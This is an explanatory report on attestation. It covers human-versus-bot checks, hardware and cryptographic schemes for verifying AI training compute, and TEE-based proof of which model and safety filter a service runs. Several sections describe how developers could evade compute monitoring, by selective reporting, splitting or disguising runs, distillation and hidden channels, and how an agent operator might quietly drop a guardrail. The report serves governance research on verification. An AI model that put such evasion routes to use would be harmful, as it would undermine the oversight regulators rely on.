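A person with a Linux desktop and no smartphone has the opposite problem. Google requires a compatible phone or tablet for its mobile verification, so they have nothing to scan the code with. As long as Google keeps the picture and audio puzzles, they lose only some time. A site that insisted on the phone would be making an additional logical mistake, because even if every genuine phone had a human user, a visitor without one would not necessarily be a bot.

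A blind person may use a screen reader, which reads out the labels that a site's developer has attached to buttons and presses the buttons on command. *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix* (Zecchini, 2026) argues from tests on real sites that accessible, standards-based pages also help AI agents complete their tasks. A system that judges visitors by how they behave on a page could therefore mistake a screen reader for a bot. Device attestation has an advantage here because it doesn't depend on how the person uses the page. But the QR code requires pointing a camera at a screen, which is difficult for someone who can't see it, and the alternatives are a visual puzzle and an audio puzzle. Someone who is both deaf and blind may be unable to pass any of the three.

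When a family shares a phone, a limit of one account per device excludes most of the family. If an app uses Google's device recall flags to limit free trials, one child's trial can stop the rest of the family from getting their own. Because the flags survive a factory reset, they could also affect someone who buys the phone second-hand.

### Making abuse expensive

A defender of device checks can accept all of this and still argue that people commit fraud for profit, so a check that makes each fake account cost more than it earns will stop most of it, even if the check never identifies a human. On this view, the check works because the operator had to buy the hundred phones.

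The argument is good, but its force depends on how many times one phone can pass. If a used phone costs $100 and passes once, each fake account costs $100, but if it passes 10,000 times before anybody blocks it, each account costs one cent, which is not much more than a human puzzle-solver charges. Most of the protection therefore comes from limiting how many times each phone can pass. The limit is enforceable only if the phones are genuine, because an attacker could otherwise create a new imitation phone whenever the old one reached its limit.

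Enforcing a limit per phone requires recognising the phone when it returns, which takes away some privacy. Apple's Private Access Tokens keep that loss small, because Apple can count a device's requests without learning which websites they were for. Google's support page for the QR challenge doesn't mention such a limit.

Cost also deters some abuse better than others. Adler and colleagues argue that paid subscriptions, which sites have introduced partly to keep bots out, weigh most on people with low incomes and are too cheap to stop the most profitable schemes. The same should hold for phones. Having to buy them could wipe out the profit from posting spam comments for tiny sums, but it would hardly deter a criminal who is emptying a bank account. A site that relies on cost to deter abuse can conclude from a pass only that the visit used up some of a phone's allowance, not that a human made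 it.

In practice, Google uses device integrity as one signal alongside user behaviour and interaction history, according to Google Cloud's *The trust platform for the agentic web*.

Google's most prominent published result is that Fraud Defense reduced account takeovers by 51% on average. Zhen credits the reduction to correlating signals from a customer's registration through to payment, and heise's *Instead of picture puzzles* describes it the same way. The QR challenge is one component of the platform, and Google has not said how much of the reduction, if any, is due to it. Zhen doesn't say what Google compared the results with or how many customers the average covers. There appears to be no independent measurement of the effect of either the platform or the challenge.

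The 51% also concerns account takeovers rather than telling people from bots. Whoever logs in with stolen details may well be a person holding a genuine phone. Google Cloud says its dedicated takeover score is 400% more effective at detecting takeover attempts than standard bot scores, which suggests recognising bots and recognising thieves are largely separate tasks.

### Credentials for people

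Adler and colleagues propose counting people directly with personhood credentials, which certify that the holder is a real person who has not already received one from the same issuer. Enrolment involves something an AI can't do remotely, such as appearing in person or presenting a physical document. A state could, for example, offer one credential to everyone with a tax number.

The holder can then prove to a website that they have a valid credential without showing it. This uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that shows a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The holder has a different pseudonym on each site, so a site can keep out someone it has banned but can't link that person to their accounts elsewhere, even with the issuer's help.

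Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single one controls who counts as a person. But one person could then hold several credentials. With four issuers, a troll could open four accounts on a forum that allows one per credential, whereas the owner of a phone farm could open one for every phone on a forum that allows one per device. Each member of the family that shares a phone could have their own credential.

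Such a credential shows that a person enrolled, but not that a person is typing. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a site will struggle to tell when someone has signed up with a credential and then let an AI run the account, except through signs such as activity at all hours. They also see a use for credentials in openly delegated accounts, where an agent such as a Dot could carry proof that some real person vouches for it. The site could suspend that person's right to vouch for agents if they ignored harm the agent did. Issuers would discourage people from selling or lending credentials by making them expire or by rechecking the holder from time to time.

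People without official identification could be left out, and Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that about 850 million people have none. Credentials may also end up tied to particular hardware, because a credential stored as ordinary data is easy to copy. The EU's age-verification project, which lets people prove they are over a certain age without giving their names, requires keys held in a phone's protected hardware for this reason, according to reports collected by Tsai (2026) in *Attestation News*. Such a scheme can count people and still exclude someone whose only device is a Linux desktop.

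World ID, from the project formerly called Worldcoin, is the best-known attempt to give each person one credential worldwide. It scans people's irises with a purpose-built device so that it can recognise anyone who tries to enrol twice. This tests uniqueness more directly than a tax number does, but people must submit to a biometric scan. Adler and colleagues note that some governments restricted Worldcoin's data collection, saying that it broke local laws, and that some of the restrictions later ended. They also caution that pairing a credential with a cryptocurrency token creates a financial relationship between issuer and holder, which complicates the incentives of both.

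### Signatures for agents

Another approach identifies bots and requires nothing of human users. With Web Bot Auth, an emerging standard, an agent's operator signs the agent's requests, and websites check the signature. Previously, sites had to rely on the agent's internet address or its user-agent string, a label that any program can set to anything. Requests from OpenAI's ChatGPT agent can carry a Chrome-like label alongside the signature, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, so the label alone would not reliably distinguish the agent from a person using Chrome.

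The signature shows which company's key signed the request. Signing does not measure hardware or software, so a site has to trust the company's account of what the agent will do.

Signing would have answered one of Amazon's complaints about Muse. Websites traditionally list unwanted automated visitors in a file called robots.txt, but Muse had declared no name that Amazon could put there (Manic, 2026, *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*). A name makes an agent easier to admit or refuse. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, runs a "signed agents" programme, which one critic quoted by Tsai calls an allowlist that developers have to apply to join.

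Cloudflare complains that websites see the agent but never the person using it (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). Cloudflare now offers a Hashed User ID that lets a site act against one account behind an agent that many people share. But the ID identifies only an account, and a person who loses one may be able to open another.

A bot that doesn't want to be recognised won't sign. Signatures help a site let welcome agents through, but the site still needs another way to judge visitors without one.

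### Looking for a body

In June 2026 Google began testing a reCAPTCHA challenge that looks for a human hand. The visitor lets the site use their camera and makes a few gestures, and Google's software extracts the positions of 21 points on the hand from the video. Of these approaches, it comes closest to testing whether a person is there at that moment. It needs no approved phone, so the person at the Linux desktop could pass with a webcam.

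Outside testers passed Google's hand-scan test within days with no live person present, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google testing controversial webcam-based reCAPTCHA that asks for a hand scan*. A remote check for a body depends on a trustworthy device, and Google had not attested that device. Google could require attestation for the device with the camera, but that would shut out the Linux user again.

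The hand gesture test is optional and limited. According to Google Cloud's *Hand gesture verification*, Google deletes the videos after the check and never associates them with a user's identity. People who can't make the gestures get the visual and audio puzzles. Even a perfect version of the test would show only that someone was present for a few seconds, and an authentication farm has plenty of people who can make the gestures.

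Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Shopify are working on anonymous Private Access Control Tokens, TechSpot reported in June 2026. A site with good reason to believe that a visitor is a person could issue the tokens, and the visitor's browser could present them to other sites. A token would show either that a human is involved or that an agent is acting for one, which would suit Dots and Muse. Mozilla opposed Web Environment Integrity in 2023 but supports this proposal, which would rely on a website's knowledge of its visitor rather than on the device. It would work worst for people whom no website knows yet.

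## Attesting how an AI model was trained

Websites use attestation to check a device at one moment, but checking how a developer trained an AI model means accounting for months of work on thousands of chips. During training, a developer repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Regulators use the amount of computing as a rough guide to how capable and risky the model may be. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps such as one multiplication). A US executive order required developers to report runs above 10^26 operations until it was revoked in January 2025. Both rules relied on the developers' own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all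 lacked an independent technical way to check such figures.

An ordinary attestation report would not fill that gap, because it describes a machine only at startup. It does not show how long a training program then ran or what data the program read. Proposals for attesting training therefore add records that the hardware makes during the run.

### Positive and negative claims

A positive claim is that something happened, for example that a training run used certain code and data and a certain amount of computing. A negative claim rules something out, such as a larger run or an undeclared one.

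| Claim | Kind | What the evidence has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| This run used this training code | Positive | The programs on the run's chips |
| This run used this dataset | Positive | The run's inputs |
| This run took 8 × 10^24 operations | Positive | Every chip that contributed to the run |
| This run used nothing from a prohibited dataset | Negative | Every input to the run |
| This site trained no model above 10^25 operations | Negative | Every chip at the site, for the whole period |
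| This developer made no undeclared run | Negative | Every chip the developer could use anywhere |

Negative claims are harder to prove than positive ones. A developer will hand over the records that support a positive claim, but a dishonest developer can leave out the records that would disprove a negative one, even if every report it does submit is genuine. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call this selective reporting in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, and add that a developer could also spread work over several data centres or cloud providers so that no verifier sees the total. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that someone could have disguised the training of BLOOM, which took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 each.

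Negative claims are easiest to prove about a single run, because a complete record can turn them into positive claims about what the run did. If the record lists every input, and every input came from datasets that an auditor has examined and cleared, then the run used no prohibited data. The same reasoning works for a whole site only if someone has established which chips are there and what each one did at all times. A developer's total access to chips has no obvious boundary, since it includes rented machines and any that the developer has hidden.

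A complete and accurate record of one training run can still be misleading. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which transfers some of the larger model's ability at much lower cost. A developer could train a large "teacher" model above a legal threshold, never release it, and distil it into a product that stays below the threshold. The product's records would be accurate, and only a check for undeclared runs would find the teacher.

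### Shavit's chip logs

Much of the later work goes back to Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which builds on an earlier idea called proof-of-learning. Training involves so much randomness that the path from the first weights to the last is hard to fake, so a developer can save snapshots along the way and later have someone rerun part of the training and compare the results. Shavit proposed moving part of the record-keeping onto the chips. Ansari describes the proposal roughly as follows.

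1. Firmware on each AI chip periodically takes a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory and hashes it.
2. The chip stores the hash or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust.
3. The developer keeps a training transcript, a record of the snapshots and data from each run.
4. Inspectors choose a sample of chips and read their logs.
5. The developer uses the transcripts to show that the logged weights came from declared training runs, and the inspectors check the transcripts.

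Under this scheme, unlike in ordinary reporting, the chip logs snapshots whether or not the developer wants it to. A logged snapshot that matches no transcript is evidence of an undeclared run, so the scheme addresses claims about what a developer did not train as well as claims about what it did. Checking a sample of chips is enough to catch a large run, because such a run occupies many chips for weeks and leaves traces on all of them.

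Checking a transcript normally requires seeing the weights and the data, which are valuable secrets for the developer. Shavit considered zero-knowledge proofs, which would keep the weights and data hidden, but judged the proofs too inefficient for work on this scale. Shavit instead proposed that both sides agree on a neutral computing cluster and run the checks there. The design of a transcript check that is both efficient and provably secure was left to future work. The logs are only as reliable as the firmware that makes them, and they exist only on chips that the inspectors know about.

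### Attesting the work inside a chip

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) on AI chips offer a way to check training without a neutral cluster. O'Gara and colleagues describe a chip that meters its own activity, ideally inside a TEE, for example by counting clock cycles. The chip signs its meter readings, so a regulator can confirm where they came from.

Signed readings show how much work a chip did, but not what the work was. Ansari reports that a classifier trained to detect AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic was right 95% of the time across ten kinds of model. The operators in that test were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against someone who disguises training as, say, a weather simulation.

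To support a claim about what the training data contains, the developer could run an agreed checking program on the data inside the TEE. The attestation report would show that the agreed program ran, and the program would sign its result, for instance that the data contained nothing from a prohibited collection. The regulator would see the result but not the data. The same method could attest the results of safety tests on a finished model.

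The main difficulty is scale. In a large run, some chips read the training data and others process only the partial results they receive, so no single chip can attest to the whole dataset. O'Gara and colleagues list this as an open question. Ansari rates the approach low, partly because, according to a 2025 report, confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support work spread across several of them. NVIDIA's Blackwell generation weakens that objection by encrypting traffic among the GPUs that serve one virtual machine. But a frontier training run involves hundreds or thousands of such machines, and a regulator would need evidence that they were all part of the same run.

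Ansari also notes that NVIDIA's H100 chips already have counters for operations, memory use and traffic between chips. Adapting them would be the cheapest way to meter training, but probably also the easiest to cheat, because NVIDIA built the counters for debugging and firmware can access them. All of these approaches fail if the operator can break into the TEE or extract its key.

### Receipts from a guarantee processor

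Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would add dedicated hardware for this purpose. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) is an interim report that sets out the design, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) developed it for ARIA, a British research funding agency.

In this design, each AI chip shares a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which sits between the AI chip and everything outside. It can read the instructions and data that pass in either direction, and encrypt and sign what comes out. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device wipes its secrets, including its signing key. The plans would be open source so rival governments could inspect them.

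The guarantee processor's basic output is a signed receipt showing what data a chip processed and how. Chips pass these receipts to one another along with the intermediate results of training, so the total can be built up from them.

1. Three devices work on the same intermediate result. Their receipts show 2 × 10^20, 3 × 10^20 and 4 × 10^20 operations.
2. A guarantee processor checks the three signatures and issues one receipt for the total, 9 × 10^20.
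3. If a regulator only needs to know whether the work stayed under 10^21 operations, the processor can issue a third receipt that confirms this and leaves out the exact figure.

Repeating this back to the random starting weights gives the total computing used to produce the finished model. The receipts have to record where each contribution came from, because results branch and rejoin. Suppose one chip spends 100 units of work on a result and sends it to two others, which each add 10 units before a fourth chip combines their outputs. Adding the two incoming totals of 110 gives 220, but the first three chips did only 120 units of work, because the sum counts the first chip's 100 units twice.

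Receipts can also contain hashes of the training data. A developer could commit to a dataset during training and later prove to an auditor who has the data exactly which files the run used. Claims about training methods are harder to prove. Petrie and colleagues think receipts might show whether a developer used a technique such as reinforcement learning, but they see no way yet to state that a model is "safe" precisely enough for a processor to check.

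The receipts cover only what passes through the devices. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could hide some computing by disguising the results of earlier work as training data, though they expect a solution. A developer could also train several modest networks separately and combine them into one larger system. Petrie and colleagues suggest that regulators require a short description of each run and look for many similar runs taking place at the same time.

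FlexHEG devices could also refuse to carry out a forbidden run, which raises the question of who would write the rules. The design has mostly not been built. In 2024 a team was building a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, without trying to meet all the security requirements. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security.

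### Adding up the receipts

Compute accounting is used to show that a site's chips did not carry out a forbidden run. The developer provides receipts for everything the chips did, and the auditor checks that the receipts add up to the site's full computing capacity. If they do, and none of them is for a forbidden run, the site had no capacity left for one.

How closely the receipts must match a site's capacity depends on how much a hidden run could achieve with the unaccounted computation. At a site with 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, receipts covering 99% of capacity would leave 10^17 operations a second unaccounted for.

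1. The whole site performs 10,000 × 10^15 = 10^19 operations a second.
2. The missing 1% amounts to 10^17 operations a second.
3. At that speed, 10^24 operations take 10^24 ÷ 10^17 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

The unexplained 1% could therefore perform more operations in less than four months than BLOOM's entire training required. The 116 days is a minimum, because the calculation assumes that the hidden chips always run at full speed, which real training does not achieve. Even then, the total would be only a tenth of the EU's threshold and under 3% of the roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. A 1% gap would not hide a frontier training run at this site, but it might at a larger one.

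| Chips at the site | Time for the missing 1% to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 12 days | 116 days |
| 200,000 | 6 days | 58 days |

A fixed percentage is therefore a poor standard. A site with 100,000 chips would have to account for 99.9% of its capacity to leave the same amount of computing unaccounted for as the 10,000-chip site. A developer could also use the missing capacity to fine-tune an existing model, which means adapting it with further training. Ansari cites an estimate that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that is less than 10^23, which the missing 1% of the 10,000-chip site could perform in under 12 days.

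The missing 1% could be 14 minutes a day on every chip rather than 100 particular chips, and an inspector who counted the machines would find nothing wrong. Receipts must therefore cover time as well as hardware, including the hours when chips are idle, restarting or under repair. Petrie and colleagues say a guarantee processor could confirm that a chip was idle or offline. Operators of large clusters also regularly replace failed chips, so the records need to follow each chip from installation to removal.

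Capacity is hard to define. If a chip reaches 40% of its peak speed during an ordinary job, the other 60% may be unavoidable waste or hidden work. To tell which, an auditor must know how fast that job should run on that hardware.

All of this concerns chips that the auditor knows about. In Petrie and colleagues' scenario for an international agreement, inspectors would monitor the factories that make advanced chips, and an international body would keep a register of all powerful AI chips. Originally, the idea behind FlexHEG was that the devices would enforce the rules themselves and no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. Petrie and colleagues gave that up for early versions, partly because devices that haven't been tested in wide use would need occasional physical inspection, and inspectors have to know where the devices are.

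Developers are also learning to train models over ordinary internet connections. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters this way, and that one run exchanged results between sites only every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether these methods can keep up with those used to train frontier models. If they can, a site's accounts will matter less and the register of chips will matter more.

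### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari's April 2026 survey compares 20 proposed mechanisms for governing AI hardware. Seven monitor how people use chips, six verify claims and seven enforce rules. Ansari rates each mechanism as "currently deployable" (working prototypes or products exist), "near-term" (only engineering remains), "requires R&D" (plausible, but with no working prototype) or "speculative" (no clear way to build it). The following ratings bear most directly on claims about training.

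| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud providers' usage and billing records | Currently deployable |
| Physical inspection of data centres | Currently deployable |
| Recognising training from power and network use | Currently deployable with cooperative operators, near-term against evasion |
| Register of advanced chips | Near-term |
| Remote attestation | Near-term using commercial TEEs, requires R&D to resist governments |
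| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Attesting workloads in TEEs | Requires R&D |
| Training transcripts, as in Shavit's proposal | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG receipts | Requires R&D |
| Several parties jointly approving a run with their keys | Speculative |

The mechanisms that work today depend largely on the operator's cooperation or on people visiting the site. Those that could support a treaty between rivals mostly lack prototypes. Ansari concludes that governments should fund the missing research and not pass laws that assume it has already succeeded.

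The survey takes its timeline from Aarne and colleagues, who estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms. It would then take about 4 more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. The total is five and a half to eight years, so a programme that began in April 2026 would finish between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari worries about the end of that range because governments can require new features in advanced chips only while a few companies make all of them. That leverage has eroded by about 2032 in the survey's pessimistic scenario and by about 2036 in its optimistic one.

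Ansari points out that the ratings are one person's reading of the published literature, and chip makers may have made undisclosed progress. The four-year deployment estimate is easier to defend because it follows from how slowly data centres replace their hardware, but it applies only to mechanisms that need new chips.

### Network taps and re-execution

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that rival states should not try to build a chip they both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by altering the chemical make-up of its transistors, a change that is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded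 only with extremely simple devices.

Cankaya's alternative leaves the AI chips unchanged and monitors the cables with network taps, which are devices that copy the traffic on a link. The scheme has five steps.

1. Taps on the links into and out of a group of AI servers hash everything that passes. Only the hashes leave the building.
2. An optical splitter sends the same hashes to the operator, who recomputes them to make sure that the inspectors' taps are not leaking anything else.
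3. The operator keeps the original traffic, or the means to reproduce it, along with a list of what each part was.
4. The inspectors choose hashes at random. The operator feeds the matching data into a sealed room at the site, which contains three separate sets of computers. The operator trusts one, the inspectors trust another, and a third party supplies the last.
5. Each set repeats the computation and compares the result with the recorded traffic. A verdict leaves the room only if all three agree.

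Each side has to trust only simple optical parts that both can examine, not the other's processors. The scheme also assumes that a cheating state wants to remain undetected. Unlike an attacker who doesn't care about discovery and can keep trying, such a state has to succeed every time, so even occasional checks can deter it.

Random checking also takes little effort. If a share p of the recorded work is false, the chance that n checks find at least one false item is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If 1% of the work is false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding a false item, and if 0.1% is false, 3,000 checks have the same chance. These figures don't depend on the size of the site. If every check covers an equal amount of work, 3,000 clean checks would extend the 116 days in the earlier example to more than three years.

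But this arithmetic covers only traffic that the taps recorded, so it misses work whose results leave the building another way, such as by radio or through the power lines. The scheme therefore needs guards, shielding, and sensors around the servers. Cankaya thinks hidden channels can realistically be held below a few thousand bits a second, but not eliminated. To check that a machine has no room for hidden work, inspectors could also fill its memory with random data and ask for pieces of it back. That would take tens of minutes for a group of servers, or hours if their disks were included.

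Cankaya's targets are for the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to be ready within weeks or months. Several parts don't exist as products, including a device that strips hidden signals from network traffic and has no reprogrammable software. The two sides would also need a procedure for deciding whether a mismatch was cheating or a fault, because false alarms could cause a treaty to collapse.

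The scheme currently suits running models better than training them. A few hundred chips can serve a model's users with little outside traffic, so a tap on their outer link records the model's inputs and outputs. In training, chips across the whole cluster constantly exchange huge amounts of data, so inspectors would have to treat the entire cluster as one sealed unit or tap its fastest internal links. Engineers are still testing whether they can tap those links at reasonable cost.

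Cankaya also disputes the goal of compute accounting as others describe it, because a total of operations, or a split between training and use, reveals little about whether a developer trained on forbidden data or used an approved model for a banned purpose. The taps are meant to identify every piece of work so that inspectors can later investigate questions nobody anticipated when the taps were installed. That gives inspectors more information than a FlexHEG total does, but the operator has to keep far more sensitive records and let the inspectors' machines process samples of them.

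### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could keep those records off the inspectors' machines entirely. The obstacle has been the extra computation, which an earlier estimate put at about 500,000 times the original work for training. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes reducing this by having the developer's own chips repeat the computation and having the proof check only samples of the result.

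1. Before training, the developer publishes a single hash that commits to the training procedure, the dataset and the starting weights.
2. The auditor picks random items from the dataset. The developer carries out one training step on them and proves that it followed the committed procedure.
3. During training, the chips hash intermediate results from every layer of the model at every step. Network taps independently hash the traffic between servers.
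4. The auditor picks a step and some random entries in its results. The developer reloads the saved weights, repeats the relevant work and proves that the entries are correct and match the earlier hashes.
5. Each proof carries a running total of operations. Once the total passes the limit declared at the start, the developer can no longer produce a valid proof.

If at least 1% of a result's entries were wrong, checking 4,605 random entries would almost certainly reveal an error. The auditor does not learn the model's weights or design. The taps are still necessary because, without independent evidence, a developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a computation that never happened. An attested network card could replace the tap, but the auditor would then have to rely on a hardware maker again.

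Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add 2–10% to the cost of training, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run. Most of that would pay for making the chips produce exactly the same result each time. Their results normally vary because they add numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding. The proofs would cost a fraction of a percent. The researchers expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for custom chips.

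The 2–10% figure is extrapolated from tests on a much smaller model running on eight GPUs, and one common way of dividing a model among chips would add more overhead until someone writes new software for it. The proposal lists 13 open problems. The most serious is that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the stage of training that computes how to adjust the weights, for a full language model in the arithmetic that GPUs use. If that is impossible, the protocol needs a new design.

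The proposal covers only the first and largest stage of training, for models that use all their weights on every input. It doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights at a time, or reinforcement learning, or runs spread over several data centres. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that the first two are increasingly important to frontier models. They also estimate that a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B would suffer hundreds of random hardware errors, and say that a cheat could try to pass off deliberate changes as such errors.

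The running total limits only runs that the developer has declared. If the developer never commits to a second run, the auditor has no hashes to challenge, so finding that run still depends on the taps or a full account of the site's chips.

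## Attesting which AI model is running

After a developer has trained a model, the question is what one server is running now, rather than what happened over months of training. Chatbot users have only the company's word for which model answers, who can read the conversation and whether a safety filter is on. Commercial services already use attestation to back up their promises about who can read the conversation, and governance researchers want to use it for the model and the filter too.

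### How private AI services work

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so its owner, Meta, can't read them. A feature that summarises unread messages needs a large model, which runs on a server and has to read the messages there. Meta therefore runs the model in a system called Private Processing, which uses confidential virtual machines on AMD processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs in confidential mode. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes roughly this sequence.

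1. Meta builds the server software and sends its hash to Cloudflare, which keeps a public log. Cloudflare returns a signature showing that the hash is on the log. Meta releases the software itself to eligible researchers.
2. The virtual machine starts with a measured boot, which runs from the firmware up to the application. It also compares the GPU's measurements with values that NVIDIA publishes, and shuts down if they don't match.
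3. A user asks for a summary. The WhatsApp app connects through a relay run by Fastly, which hides the phone's internet address from Meta, and sends a nonce.
4. The virtual machine creates a new key pair. It asks the AMD chip to sign a report that covers the measurements, the nonce and the new public key.
5. The app checks the signature against AMD's root key, a copy of which it carries. It also checks the firmware version, Cloudflare's signatures, and a list of revoked software.
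6. If every check passes, the app encrypts the messages so that only that virtual machine can read them, and sends them.

The report has to cover the public key because an operator could otherwise show the app a genuine report from one machine and receive the messages on another. The log protects against Meta building a special version of the software to spy on one person. The app would reject a version that was missing from the log, and researchers could find a version that was on it. The relay helps too, since Meta can't easily steer a particular user to a particular machine without knowing whose request is arriving.

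Meta keeps the model's weights and system prompts (standing instructions to the model) private. They appear on the log only as hashes, so a researcher can see that Meta changed the model but not what it changed. Cloudflare's log also lacks the tree structure that some transparency logs use to let outsiders verify that nobody has removed an entry, so outsiders have to trust Cloudflare on this.

In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a post written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Gloria Z (2026) finds the same pattern in services from Apple, Google and the smaller company Tinfoil. A model's owner can likewise protect the weights by releasing the decryption key only to a machine that passes attestation.

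### The same check for an auditor

An auditor can verify a service much as the user's app does. A regulator might, for example, require every request to pass through a certain safety filter.

1. The developer puts the model, the filter and the code that connects them into one software build, with no route to the model that skips the filter.
2. The auditor reads the code, tests the filter, and establishes which hash the finished build produces.
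3. The auditor sends each of the developer's servers a nonce, and each server returns an attestation report.
4. The auditor checks that every report contains the approved hash.

The auditor learns that the filter is in place without seeing anyone's conversations. Gloria Z suggests that the same approach could enforce age limits without telling the company who its users are, or let outsiders check that a government is not using an AI system for surveillance. She presents this as an answer to people who think preventing misuse requires reading private chats.

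She also argues that governments would have to push companies to adopt special governance chips, whereas companies already pay for confidential computing because customers want privacy. Auditors could therefore build their checklist on equipment that exists for other reasons. This argument is persuasive for the chips, the log and the code that checks reports, but weaker for the filter, because customers who pay for privacy have no particular reason to pay for a rule that restricts what they can ask.

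The second step is the hardest. Connecting a hash to source code normally requires a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. Gloria Z notes that full reproducibility is not the norm. AI developers also treat much of the software that runs their models as a trade secret, and she leaves open whether an auditor can judge a system properly without seeing the secret parts.

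Parts of the WhatsApp system already resemble what an auditor would need. Its log has separate entries for system prompts and for the thresholds of Meta's "integrity checks". The security firm NCC Group (2025) reviewed the system, and the models it examined included one called Output Guard. But all of these serve Meta's own rules, and Meta doesn't publish the prompts or the models.

### An audit that neither side can cheat

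A model has to be tested before an auditor can approve it, but developers don't want to hand over their weights, and auditors don't want to hand over test questions that a developer could train the model on. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) keep both secret by running the test inside a TEE. The developer sends the TEE the encrypted model and the auditor sends it the encrypted test, each after checking the TEE's attestation report. The TEE runs the test and publishes a signed statement linking the hashes of the model and the test to the score. When a user later talks to the model, a second TEE checks that the model it has loaded has the same hash, then signs a statement covering the prompt, the answer and the audit score.

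The researchers built this on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no access to a GPU. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, compressed so that each weight took 4 bits instead of 16. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), a summarisation test, and ToxicChat, which includes attempts to provoke toxic answers. The table compares the enclave with an ordinary server using the same number of processor cores, and with a rented GPU running the uncompressed model. Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes.

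| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary quality (BERT score, higher is better) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues' headline figure of 21.7 times compares the ordinary processor with the GPU, and the enclave costs 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor. Generating 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the GPU. Most of the extra cost comes from not using a GPU, and the researchers expect a version on confidential GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as normal.

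The researchers attribute the lower accuracy to the compression and to the model taking in less text at once. The enclave had little to do with it, since the ordinary processor did about as badly with the same compressed model. The gap matters because a developer may want to audit a compressed model and deploy the full one. For that case, the researchers' protocol has a TEE compress the model and attest that the small version came from the large one. This attestation doesn't show that the two behave alike, and on MMLU they scored 7.5 percentage points apart.

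All parties also have to trust the maker of the TEE, in this case Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several makes of hardware, so that readers can choose which result to believe. That makes a false result harder to pass off, but it puts the weights and the test questions at greater risk, because each TEE receives both and a break in any one of them would expose them.

Later work supports the expectation that GPUs will help. In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) attested models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on an Intel TDX machine with an NVIDIA H100. Attestation took 46–66% of the running time for a single prompt but only 4–11% for a chat of 50 prompts. The slowest step was hashing the whole model, which took about 27 seconds for the largest and is done only once per chat. The baseline machine was already in confidential mode, so these figures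 leave out any slowdown from the mode itself. Each model also fitted on one GPU, unlike frontier models.

### Proof that a filter ran

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, tested the filter rule directly. They considered someone using an AI agent run by a stranger, such as a bot on the messaging service Telegram. The bot's developer says it runs a well-known safety filter, or guardrail, but may have left the filter out to save money, or changed it.

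In this system, an open-source program containing the guardrail runs inside a Nitro Enclave. The developer then loads the private agent into the enclave, and the program passes all of the agent's inputs and outputs through the guardrail. For each answer, the enclave signs a document that mainly contains the program's measurement and a hash of the user's message together with the response. A user can compute both values independently and compare them with the signed ones. The agent stays secret because the measurement doesn't cover it.

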